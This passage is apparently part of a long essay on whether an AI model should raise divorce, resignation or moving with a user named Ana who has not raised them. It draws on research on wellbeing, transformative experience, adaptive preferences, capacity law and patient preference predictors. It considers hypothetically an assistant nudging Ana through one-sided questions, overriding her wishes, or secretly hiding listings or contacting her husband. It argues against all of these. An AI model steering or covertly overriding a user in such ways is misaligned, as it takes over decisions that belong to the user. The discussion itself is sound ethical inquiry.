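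The honeymoon effect also casts some doubt on Levitt's result for quitting. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect lasts a year or two, and Levitt measured happiness at six months, so some of the gain may have been temporary. He can't easily check by asking his participants again, because they may now know the study's purpose and results, which would make their answers unreliable.

### A new place

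Some of the best evidence on moving comes from people who moved because of something other than their own plans. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2016) cites two such experiments. In the American experiment Moving to Opportunity, families received vouchers to leave high-poverty areas for less poor ones, and a 2016 analysis by Chetty, Hendren and Katz found that this improved long-term outcomes for young children. In the other, randomly chosen workers received an $8.50 bus ticket, which had large economic effects. But people who leave very poor places have more to gain than most, so neither result is much of a guide to Ana's prospects in another city.

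Nakamura and colleagues studied a prosperous town on the Westman Islands, off the coast of Iceland, where a volcano erupted without warning in January 1973. Everyone had to leave within hours. The eruption destroyed about 30% of the houses, and a government fund compensated their owners. Most residents eventually came back, but 42% of those whose houses were destroyed stayed away, compared with 27% of those whose houses survived.

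The lava worked much like Levitt's coin, making some people move who would otherwise have gone home. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that moving raised the earnings of people who were under 25 at the time by $27,000 a year, almost as much as the average earnings of those whose houses survived, and added almost four years to their schooling. In a later version of the paper, they estimate that children gained about 83% in earnings and 3.5 years of schooling, and acknowledge "a substantial amount of statistical uncertainty". The calculation assumes that losing a house changed people's later earnings only by making them move, although their families also received cash for the house.

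The earnings of people over 25 fell somewhat, though the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had already chosen their careers, while the young could still train for something else. Nakamura and colleagues think the young gained so much because the islands offered little work outside fishing, and those who stayed away were the people fishing suited least. Others of the same age might have lost by moving. Comparing average incomes would have hidden all of this, because the movers mostly went to places where people earned less than on the islands.

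### From an average to one person

The averages also conceal a lot of variation between people. Gardner and Oswald's figures make it possible to estimate how much. Between the year before a break-up and the year after, strain fell by 1.97 points on average, with a standard error of 0.42. A standard error is roughly the spread of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of people, which was about 350. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, was therefore about

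0.42 × √350 ≈ 8 points.

If the individual changes followed a bell curve, about 40% of people were more strained a year after the break than a year before it. Divorce did not necessarily harm all of them, because answers also vary with health, work and how the past week went. But an average improvement of two points is small compared with a spread of eight, so an assistant can infer little from it about how Ana would fare.

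The economist Oleksandr Zhylyevskyy used survey answers from nearly 3,900 American couples to study divorce. He estimated that in about one divorce in four, the people involved might have been happier if they had stayed married, according to Phys.org's *Study: One in four divorces 'inefficient'* (2012). Even if that figure is right, we can't tell from it which divorces those were.

Averages are more useful for correcting general beliefs. If Ana said that divorced people never get over it, the assistant could tell her that strain usually falls within two years, though satisfaction may not return to the level of the marriage's better years. If she expected a new job to make her happy for good, it could mention that job satisfaction often rises after a change and then falls. It could then ask about circumstances that seem to matter, such as whether she has young children or what work she could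 do in the other city. All of this depends on Ana having raised the subject.

If Ana hasn't, the assistant can't tell which average applies. The divorce studies cover people who separated, and Levitt's study covers people who were close to a decision. Ana may belong to neither group, and none of these studies measured what happens when someone who wasn't considering separation is prompted to leave. The nearest parallel is the Icelandic eruption, which displaced people who had no plans to move. Adults over 25 who moved because of it earned no more than they would have if they had stayed.

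## Decisions that cannot be undone and that change the person who makes them

After the eruption, the Icelanders whose houses had survived could go home, and most did. A mistake about Ana's marriage would also matter less if she could reverse it. But most large decisions fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible, so an assistant can't simply sort them into those two groups.

| Decision | What Ana could get back | What that would cost | How long it stays possible |
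|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | The marriage, if her husband agrees | A second upheaval, on top of the legal fees | Until one of them finds someone else or is too hurt to try |
| Resignation | A similar job, occasionally the same one | Weeks or months without pay, perhaps a lower position | Until the employer fills the post or her skills go out of date |
| Move | The old city, though perhaps not the old home | Another deposit and another van | Often for years, if she can still afford the rent |

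Divorce usually looks the hardest to undo because going back takes another person's consent, but the details can change that. A couple who live apart for three months without seeing a lawyer may get back together easily, while a researcher who resigns from the only post in her field may never find another. Some losses also remain after a decision is reversed. If Ana and her spouse reconcile after two years, their children will still have spent that time moving between two homes.

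The step that is hardest to take back may come early. Ana can look at flats for a year without anyone knowing, but if she tells her husband she wants a divorce and changes her mind the next morning, he has still heard it. The assistant is in a similar position with her. If it doesn't mention separation today, it can still do so next month, but once it has suggested separation, it can't make her forget.

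### What waiting is worth

When a decision is hard to undo, keeping the choice open until more is known has a benefit that economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 while considering the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year.

Suppose that staying is worth 0 to Ana and that leaving is worth either +10 or −10, with equal chance. If she waits a year, at a cost of 1, she will find out which. Her options are then worth

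leaving now, for good: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

waiting, then leaving only if it is right: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

leaving now, if she can reverse a mistake for 1: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5.

Waiting is worth 4 because it lets her avoid the bad outcome. But she does slightly better by trying if the loss from going back is less than 2. This assumes that she would notice a mistake quickly and that nothing bad would happen in the meantime.

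The second line assumes that waiting gives Ana the answer. If what she learned during the year pointed to the right choice only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth nothing. So an assistant that advised her to wait would need some idea of what she might learn, such as whether treatment helps her sleep or whether her husband will agree to see a counsellor.

Staying can also be irreversible, and the sum leaves this out. If Ana is 39 and wants a child, she may lose the chance by waiting a year. A job offer in the other city may expire on Friday. If there is an 80% chance that the opportunity disappears while she waits, waiting is again worth nothing. If her husband abuses her, she can't get back the years she stays, so the loss from waiting is much more than 1. If it is above 5, she would do better to leave at once, even without knowing how it would turn out. For some people, then, an assistant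 that advises waiting is recommending the riskier choice.

### Big decisions and small steps

Option value assumes that Ana will judge the result by the same standards throughout. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) doubts that people's largest choices work this way. She suggests that decision theory, like Newtonian physics, holds for middle-sized cases but not for very small or very large ones. In a very small decision, such as which of two identical cans of soup to take, people have no reason to prefer either and just pick one. A very big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to judge it, and the person cannot go back to who they were before.

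In a footnote, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He then had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

She advises aiming for a reasonable decision when the best one can't be calculated. People can make the change more gradual and keep the option of reversing it, as couples do when they live together before they marry. Ana could stay with her sister for a month before signing a lease, which would let her learn something while it was still easy to go back.

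But small steps have their own danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes how love changes people through a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which seems momentous. People can presumably leave a marriage in the same way. If an assistant suggested a weekend away, then a short lease, then a separate bank account, Ana could end up divorced without ever deciding to divorce.

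### Paul's argument

Even a month at her sister's wouldn't show Ana what it is like to be divorced. In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without it and changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the end of a long relationship as another example, especially for someone whose identity revolves around her partner. Changing career or country may also qualify.

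In the standard theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. Paul objects that Ana can't supply the values. The value of life after a divorce depends heavily on what it would be like, which she won't know until she lives it. Even if someone gave her the right figures, they might be right only by the standards of the woman she would become. She may care about loyalty now and independence in three years, and the theory has no rule for choosing between those standards.

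Better data could correct the forecasting errors in the break-up experiments. But on Paul's view, Ana would still be unable to judge the value of her own divorce, even with perfect statistics on everyone else's.

The change may even be so great that the later person hardly seems the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If Ana takes her vows as seriously as he takes his ideals, she may not see a future divorced Ana's contentment as a benefit to herself.

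### Can Ana know enough to choose?

Some philosophers reply that people can learn a good deal about an experience before they have it. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Ana may have lived alone before she married, or watched a close friend go through a divorce. Paul answers that if those experiences taught Ana enough, a divorce would not be transformative for her. That answer preserves Paul's definition, but it means nobody can tell whether the argument applies to Ana without knowing her history.

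Nomy Arpaly attributes this ignorance to poor imagination. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though they could have worked it out. If much of Ana's ignorance comes from details that never occurred to her, writing out an ordinary week in the new flat would reduce it.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a box that pleases everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe what they saw, and say it would be rational to look. But divorce, unlike the box, doesn't please everyone, as the British data showed. Sarah Moss adds that an average can mislead someone who may belong to an unusual group. In her example, half of all women who give birth call it miraculous,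 but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't put her own chance at 50%.

Rachel McKinnon replies that someone who is severely depressed before a gender transition may reasonably choose to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like, because continuing as they are would be terrible. A woman whose husband hits her is in a similar position. This reply is convincing when staying is dangerous, but it offers little help to someone whose marriage is merely dull.

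Kauppinen's *What's So Great About Experience?* probably has the most useful answer for more ordinary marriages. He argues that people overestimate how much their choices will affect how life feels, and that other goods, including achievement, matter more. Ana can find out a fair amount about her prospects at work, her income and how often she would see her children, even if she can't know what her evenings would feel like.

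Paul thinks these replies overlook that people want to make such decisions by their own values, not by other people's reports. She suggests Ana ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. That seems a poor reason to give a husband or a child for leaving. The question also gives no guidance if staying would change Ana as much as leaving.

People do seem to care about choosing for themselves, though. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to imagine choosing between two romantic partners, one who was the better match according to an accurate method and one who felt right. Most leaned strongly towards the one who felt right. Ana might therefore accept the assistant's calculations about her tax and reject equally good ones about her marriage without being inconsistent.

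### Weighing one Ana against another

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) offers a way to choose when a person's values will change. It treats the person as a group of selves at different times, each of whom puts a value on every life the person might lead. The chooser gives each self a weight, then for each life multiplies each self's value by that weight and adds up the results. Every self should normally get some weight, but people may give more to selves they identify with.

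Suppose that Ana would rather stay today but would come to love her new life if she left.

| | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 12 | 8 |
| Ana two years after leaving | 4 | 28 |

If Ana stays, her values don't change, so staying is worth 12 whatever the weights. Pettigrew's examples give the present self three times the weight of the future one. With those weights, leaving is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 28 = 13, so Ana should leave, even though she doesn't want to today. If she identified less with her future self and gave it a weight of one tenth, leaving would be worth 10 and she should stay. Leaving is better only if her future self's weight is above one fifth, and nothing in Ana's record shows whether it is.

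Past selves can count too, particularly if they made sacrifices for the present one. If Ana gave up a career for this marriage ten years ago, her past self may have some claim on the decision. It isn't obvious whether that past self would want her to save the marriage or get the career back.

Now suppose that Ana values leaving at 13 and staying at 12, but that the divorce would embitter her. Two years later, she would value the life she had chosen at 3 and the marriage at 1, so she would still be glad she had left. But leaving is worth only ¾ × 13 + ¼ × 3 = 10.5, which is less than the 12 for staying, so she should stay.

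Predicting that Ana will thank the assistant one day is not enough to justify steering her. Harman calls this mistake "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In one example, a woman with a virus can conceive now, in which case her child will very probably develop cancer at about forty, or wait three months and avoid the risk. If she conceives now, she will later be glad she did, because she will love that particular child, but she still has good reason to wait.

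Paul objects that the method treats Ana's future self as a third party whose interests Ana must balance against her own, when the whole difficulty is that Ana will become that person. Paul also objects that it puts both selves on one scale. The later Ana's 28 may mean that her life is far better, or only that she has become more enthusiastic about everything. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but philosophers still disagree about whether such comparisons work.

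The assistant also doesn't know any of the numbers. Pettigrew would allow some nudges towards decisions that change people's values, but only if the nudger knows that the person would agree both before and after, given the weights that person has set. If the person hasn't set any, the nudger needs strong evidence of what weights they would set. He also thinks it wrong for a government to shape its citizens' ends in ways they would not have chosen, and suggests the same may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose agent reads Ana's email and handles her money might well have that kind of power over her.

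### When persuasion is interference

Arguing openly with Ana can also be a problem. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become. In one of his examples, a man is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to teach, and his best friend considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi thinks even rational persuasion can infringe the right if she argues too early, too forcefully, or as if she knew what teaching would be like for him. It also matters whether he asked for her opinion. The right isn't absolute, and other people may stop someone who wants to kill in order to see how it changes him.

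In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) reject such a right. They argue that it covers some choices it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interfering in transformative choices is justified much less often than people assume.

Akhlaghi writes about stopping people from making a change, whereas Ana's assistant might prompt one. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) is closer to her case because it defends a right not to undergo transformative experiences. On this view, someone who turns one down affirms the choices that made her who she is. If Ana stays because she once promised to, she is shaping her own life just as much as if she left.

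### Contentment that comes from giving up

Ana's present wishes have counted for a lot so far. But in one of the invented versions of her, her husband belittles her and she does not want to leave him. Perhaps she is content only because she stopped hoping for anything better. Philosophers call this kind of want an adaptive preference. Jon Elster based the idea on the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought people adapt their preferences unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

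Serene Khader instead calls a person's preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and examining it in better conditions might persuade them to change it. The person need not be irrational. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* gives Khader's example of a woman who risks HIV because refusing her husband could cost her her income and her physical safety. She is making the best of very bad options and doesn't prefer the risk.

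This gives an assistant a reason to speak in some cases. If Ana mentions in passing that her husband mocks her in front of friends and adds that all husbands do, her contentment may rest partly on a false belief. The assistant could tell her that many husbands don't, without giving a view on whether she should leave.

The same idea could excuse overriding almost anyone. An assistant that suspects Ana has adapted can dismiss her happiness, and one that assumes she is afraid can dismiss her anniversary dinner. Ordinary recovery also looks much like adaptation from outside. Texan voters came to like their new governor, for example, and few people would want to try to reverse that.

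Khader warns would-be helpers against several specific mistakes, and an assistant could make all of them with Ana. It might blame low self-esteem for her staying when she can't afford the rents and needs money more than a change in attitude. It might overlook what she gets in exchange for putting up with her husband, such as a home near her children's school. Or it might mistake a religious view of marriage for a sign of deprivation. There is evidence that adaptation happens. In a study of British people born in 1970, past disadvantage strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education did so. But LibreTexts also cites a review of research on poorer countries that found only limited support for this kind of adaptation.

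Even a correct diagnosis may not justify trying to change someone. According to Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019), the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo suggests that a preference that was bad for a person at first can become good for her as she builds her identity around it. The same intervention might then help a woman who married two years ago and harm one who married thirty years ago. Khader's remedy is to work out with the people concerned what a better life would be. She has public institutions in mind, but an assistant can at least have that conversation with the person. It would have to share its diagnosis to do so, and a nudge would bypass the conversation.

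### What "better off" can mean

A popular way to test whether a change made people better off is to ask them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Ana, for example, might be glad of her choice whether she stays or leaves. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might sometimes show which choice is better, despite serious doubts about whether the goods involved can be compared.

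Ana would probably want some things both now and in two years, such as good sleep, enough money and safety at home. If leaving her marriage would improve all of these and she would lose little else, it makes sense to call her better off, even if her view of the value of marriage changes. Basic safety may count even when she denies that it matters, because people can get used to danger.

Most decisions to leave involve a trade, though. Ana might gain peace and independence but lose half the household's income and some of her time with her children, and break a promise she meant to keep. Before and after leaving, she may know exactly what she gains and loses, yet judge differently whether it is worth it. Then "better off" has no meaning until someone decides how much each judgment should count, and Ana has the best claim to decide that. If she asks, an assistant can tell her what she would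 probably gain and lose, but telling her that she would be better off would make that decision for her.

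## How clinicians treat capacity, unwise choices and questions the patient did not raise

Doctors often think a patient is making a mistake. A man with a badly infected foot may refuse the amputation that would probably save his life, and his surgeon can't overrule him just because the odds favour surgery. The surgeon first has to ask whether the man is able to make this decision. Medicine and law call that ability capacity. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that professionals assess it for a specific decision at a particular time. Someone might be able to choose a flat but not manage an inheritance, or be unable to do either during a fever and able to do both a week later.

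### Four abilities

Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed the most influential way of assessing capacity, which divides it into four abilities. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* lists these abilities for medical treatment and notes that, with suitable changes, they also apply to other decisions. The table adapts them to a decision by Ana to leave her husband.

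| Ability | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Understanding | She can take in the relevant facts, such as what a divorce does to a household's income |
| Appreciation | She sees that those facts apply to her, and that it is her own income that would fall |
| Reasoning | She can compare leaving with staying and explain how she got from the facts to her choice |
| Expressing a choice | She can say which she wants |

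A serious lack of any one of these abilities may mean that a person can't decide for herself. Each ability comes in degrees, but the verdict on her capacity is yes or no, and a "no" allows others to decide for her.

Appreciation causes the most trouble. *Assessment of decisional capacity* found two main ways of measuring it. Some tests check whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, while others check whether they can foresee the consequences of their decision. If an assistant borrowed the first method, it could count Ana's statement that her marriage is fine as a failure to acknowledge the problem, and so consider her unfit to reject its diagnosis until she accepted it. The second method avoids this, because Ana can foresee what staying would involve and still disagree with the assistant about whether staying is worthwhile.

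Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, Swedish psychiatrists said that one important factor in assessing capacity was whether the patient was making a medically sound decision. For a psychiatrist who uses this factor, a patient's disagreement with medical advice counts against their capacity. The interviews also covered patients who had capacity despite a serious psychiatric disorder, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show that a patient lacks capacity.

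### The right to make an unwise decision

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Others may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise, or before they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her decide. The Act's official notes give examples of such help, including a place where she feels comfortable and an expert who can help her express her views.

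The word "merely" leaves room for an unwise decision to prompt a closer look at capacity. Under the Act's code of practice, a decision that is obviously irrational or out of character may justify one, though it doesn't prove incapacity by itself. The Act also requires that the person be unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so bad judgment in a healthy person never counts as incapacity.

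The drafters deliberately left appreciation out of the wording, but judges still use the idea. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons English judges gave for their capacity rulings, and the largest group concerned whether people could apply information to themselves.

Suppose Ana is resigning from a secure job to open a bakery with her savings, and the assistant correctly estimates an 80% chance that she will lose the money. If she knows the odds and wants to try, her decision may be unwise, but she is able to make it. The estimate is a good reason for the assistant to tell her the odds when she asks for help with her business plan, but not a reason to hold back her resignation letter.

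Believing that Ana is choosing badly therefore gives an assistant no authority over her. It would first need evidence that she can't make the decision, and its low opinion of her choice isn't that evidence. Even if she did lack capacity, noticing this wouldn't give the assistant the right to decide for her. The Act requires anyone who decides for another person to act in that person's best interests and consider options that restrict their freedom less. For a few very personal decisions, including consent to marriage, it doesn't let anyone else decide.

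### Whether the standard should rise with the stakes

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed in their 1989 book *Deciding for Others* that the standard for capacity should depend on how much the patient stands to lose. They saw the test as a compromise between respecting people's choices and protecting them from harm. If a choice carries little risk, a modest grasp of the facts is enough, but a patient who wants to refuse a life-saving treatment should have to show a much better one. The same patient can therefore have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

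Appelbaum has also argued for stricter tests of capacity when the likely consequences are more serious, according to *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*. That study examined nine Dutch cases of euthanasia or assisted suicide from 2012 to 2016 and found that doctors did not seem to have applied a strict test, even though the consequence was death. One doctor wrote that a patient lacked some of the four abilities and still judged her competent.

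Critics such as Mark Wicclair objected to the asymmetry between accepting and refusing. In a hypothetical case that illustrates their objection, an assessor can score Ana's abilities from 0 to 100, and she scores 60.

| What the assessor believes | Score needed to stay | Score needed to leave | What Ana may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is dangerous | 50 | 80 | Only stay |
| Staying is dangerous | 80 | 50 | Only leave |

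Ana's mind is the same in both rows, but what she may do depends on the assessor's opinion of her marriage. This is an indirect form of paternalism. The assessor never openly overrules a capable woman, because the standard has already risen too high for her to meet.

Defenders can reply that staying and leaving are different decisions, and that one may require more understanding. That is reasonable when the riskier choice is also more complicated, but often the riskier choice is simple. Refusing an amputation, for example, is dangerous but quite easy to understand. A milder version of the proposal keeps the required level of ability fixed but makes the assessor check more carefully when a mistake would be grave, so Ana might have to answer more questions before a drastic step.

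The milder version seems much safer for an assistant. The assistant judges both the stakes and what she wants from the same one-sided record, so if the standard rose with the stakes, an error in that record would distort both its judgment of what she wants and the standard it applies.

### Real grounds for doubt

Suppose Ana's messages change abruptly. For five nights she writes at four in the morning that she no longer needs sleep. She has resigned, she wants to put all her savings into three flats before noon, and she answers every question about risk by insisting that nothing can go wrong for her now. These are typical signs of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence that occurs in bipolar disorder. She may understand that buyers can lose money but be unable to see that she could lose hers, which would be a failure of appreciation.

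The assistant can see from eight months of messages how far she is from her usual self, which a doctor who met her that morning wouldn't know. But it can't examine her, and a new love affair or too much of a stimulant could lead her to write some of the same messages.

The assistant can still tell her what has changed, ask how she has been sleeping, and suggest that she speak to a doctor or someone she trusts. If she has told it to transfer the savings, it can decline to do so that night and explain why. Declining interferes less than deciding for her, since she can still go to the bank herself, and waiting makes sense when her judgment may recover within days or weeks. If she says she might kill herself, getting her immediate help comes before any discussion of flats or marriage, and the assistant should give her an emergency number or a crisis line.

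The assistant shouldn't secretly hide the listings, cancel emails she has written, or tell her husband that she is ill because it suspects she is. A danger to life might justify more intervention than a doubtful purchase would. Because capacity is specific to a decision, a good reason to doubt her judgment about three flats wouldn't show that she is wrong about her marriage or unable to make decisions about it.

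### How well relatives guess

When a patient can't decide, doctors often ask a relative, known as a surrogate, to choose as the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. Much like Ana's assistant, the surrogate has to work out a wish that the person has not stated.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

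Those discussions may even do some harm. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, reports that in past research the only apparent effect of earlier conversations was that surrogates became less likely to say they didn't know. After eight months of conversation, an assistant could easily become more confident in the same way without becoming more accurate.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. The 68% figure doesn't fit that if chance means a coin toss, but a coin toss is a weak standard. If 70% of patients would want a treatment, a surrogate who always says yes is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patients. Likewise, an assistant that assumed no user was weighing separation would be right for 96% of the users in the earlier illustration but useless to the other 4%.

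The same paper also cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A surrogate who remembers exactly what a patient said three years ago may therefore still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

### A program that predicts a patient's wishes

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing some of this guesswork with statistics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to survey a large population about imaginary treatments, then predict an unconscious patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares the method to sentencing an offender by how often people of the same race reoffend.

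Brian Earp and colleagues answered this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They propose further training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. The model would predict what this patient would choose, and might point to the evidence. In one of their examples, a man had emailed a friend that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as the friend's father did after a stroke.

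Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested related systems:

| Who or what made the prediction | What it predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, across 16 studies | Treatment wishes in imaginary situations | 68% |
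| Machine-learning models trained on 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Whether a person would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown some of a person's earlier choices | The same person's choices between treatments | About 70% |

The Swiss result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which tested one model that used only demographic facts, one that used the kind of data found in medical records, and one that used richer information about the person's values. All three predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised Earp's proposal. The GPT-4 result comes from *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, in which accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Current models may well do better than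 GPT-4, which is old, but GPT-4 had a person's direct answers to very similar questions, which are far better evidence than a request about rents.

Some critics doubt that such a program is needed even if it works. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the family can read any clear statement about the treatment in the patient's messages, and that without one the model fills the gap with what is typical of people in general, while sounding like the patient. Training also removes information about whether a remark was a joke, whom it was for and how long ago it was made. Marchegiani would instead have a program find the patient's own words and show them with their date and source, so that the family can judge how much weight to give them.

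The argument is a little too simple, since evidence often falls between a clear statement and nothing at all. Someone who has turned down painkillers after three operations has said nothing about ventilators, but their family would be right to consider those refusals when deciding about one. Still, quoting users' own words back to them seems a good habit for an assistant. If Ana asks why it thinks she is unhappy, it can show her the four requests and let her explain them. It would also have to include the anniversary dinner, because selected quotations can mislead as badly as a summary.

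Sharadin also objects that such a system might shape the preferences it predicts, as the simulated recommender did. This risk is small for an unconscious patient, who can't hear the prediction, but greater for Ana, who reads what the assistant writes every day.

Earp and colleagues reply to most of their critics by comparing prediction with relying on surrogates. Surrogates are often wrong, many find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have no one to act for them. An imperfect prediction could therefore be an improvement, especially if relatives and doctors treat it as one piece of evidence. That defence depends on the patient being unable to answer. Ana can answer, so a program that is right 70% of the time would be a poor substitute for asking her.

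One suggestion in the debate does suit people who can still speak for themselves. Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite, propose using the predictor to draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes in case they lose capacity, which the person then corrects. The program's guess becomes a stated preference only after the person has read it, and a guess in an assistant's memory has not been through that check.

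### Divorce in the therapist's office

Marriage therapists often form opinions about whether their clients should stay together, and their professional rules limit what they do with those opinions. South Carolina's state code requires therapists to respect clients' right to make decisions and to help them understand the consequences. Therapists must also "clearly advise" clients that a decision about marital status is the client's responsibility. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's 2015 *Code of Ethics* had a very similar rule, which listed divorce, separation and reconciliation among the decisions that belong to clients. A revised version took effect on January 1, 2026.

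Under such a rule, a therapist may mention divorce, but the decision belongs to the client. The therapist must also tell the client this, presumably because clients in distress may treat a therapist's remark as a verdict. An assistant could easily follow both parts of the rule, but its setting is different. A client has come to the therapist to talk about the marriage and expects the subject to come up, while Ana asked the assistant for a list of rents.

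Motivational interviewing gives more detailed guidance on how to talk to someone who is undecided. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this style of counselling, at first for problem drinkers. The counsellor usually has a goal in mind. She asks about the client's own reasons for drinking less and dwells on them, because people tend to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

For the same reason, Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral, giving both sides equal time and attention, when it isn't their place to favour an outcome, such as whether a client should have a child or donate a kidney. Divorce usually belongs with these cases because only the client can say how much the marriage is worth to her, but a counsellor needn't be neutral about a client's safety.

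This kind of neutrality is harder than avoiding advice, because the assistant can nudge Ana through its questions without recommending anything. Suppose it asks "What would be easier if you lived alone?", which sounds like an open question, and then asks three more about the advantages of living alone. Ana will list reasons to leave in her own words, and she may find them more convincing than anything the assistant could have written. To be neutral, the assistant would have to ask just as patiently what she would miss.

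In a 2015 review, Miller and Gary Rose concluded that going through the pros and cons tends to weaken undecided people's commitment to change. If that holds for marriages, an assistant that helped Ana list both sides fairly would still make her somewhat more likely to stay. The assistant could at least tell her that writing such a list may affect her decision.

### Asking about violence at home

Doctors do routinely ask about one marital matter unprompted, which is violence by a partner. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of experts that advises on preventive care, recommends that clinicians ask women of reproductive age about it even when there are no recognised signs. USPSTF's *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse* (2025) repeats the panel's 2018 advice. The definition of violence it uses includes stalking and psychological aggression, such as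 restricting a partner's access to money.

Clinicians have good reason to ask about abuse, because fear and a lack of support keep many people from disclosing it unless asked directly. Some don't disclose it even then. They may worry about the clinician's reaction, distrust the police or fear losing their children. People are more likely to disclose abuse when they have a good relationship with the clinician and are in a private, safe place.

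Short questionnaires work fairly well. One of them, HARK, asks about humiliation, fear, rape and physical harm. It identifies 80% of women who have experienced violence in the past year and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 women, 15% of whom have experienced it, the results would be

correctly flagged: 15,000 × 0.80 = 12,000

wrongly flagged: 85,000 × 0.05 = 4,250

share of flagged women who have experienced violence: 12,000 / 16,250 = 74%.

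The figure of 81,000 correctly flagged women in the recommendation must be an error, because only 15,000 of the women have experienced violence. The 74% is far higher than the 20% in the earlier calculation about Ana, partly because the questions are direct and partly because the problem is more common. If only 4% of the women had experienced violence, the same questionnaire would be correct for 40% of those it flagged.

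However, in three trials with 3,759 women, screening for intimate partner violence did not reduce violence or improve quality of life or mental health compared with no screening. HealthDay's *USPSTF screen women of reproductive age for intimate partner violence* (2025) gives the follow-up as three to 18 months. Women who screened positive received brief education and information about where to get help, but the trials did not report how many women went on to receive intensive services.

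Longer support has done better, at least during and after pregnancy. In one trial, counsellors saw women about five times over five months and worked on whichever problems each woman had, including violence, depression and smoking. Among the 306 who had reported violence at the start, the odds of further violence were about half those in the comparison group. Two trials of home visits over one to two years also found less violence, though in one the difference could have been due to chance (7.50 incidents per woman per year, against 9.55).

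The recommendation for women who are not pregnant is therefore partly an extrapolation. The USPSTF found no trials of similarly intensive support for them, and no trial that directly compared screening followed by such support with no screening. It judged the overall benefit to be moderate because the questionnaires work, the support helps pregnant women and new mothers, and studies have found little harm. That judgment is reasonable, but the evidence is much thinner than the recommendation's wide use suggests.

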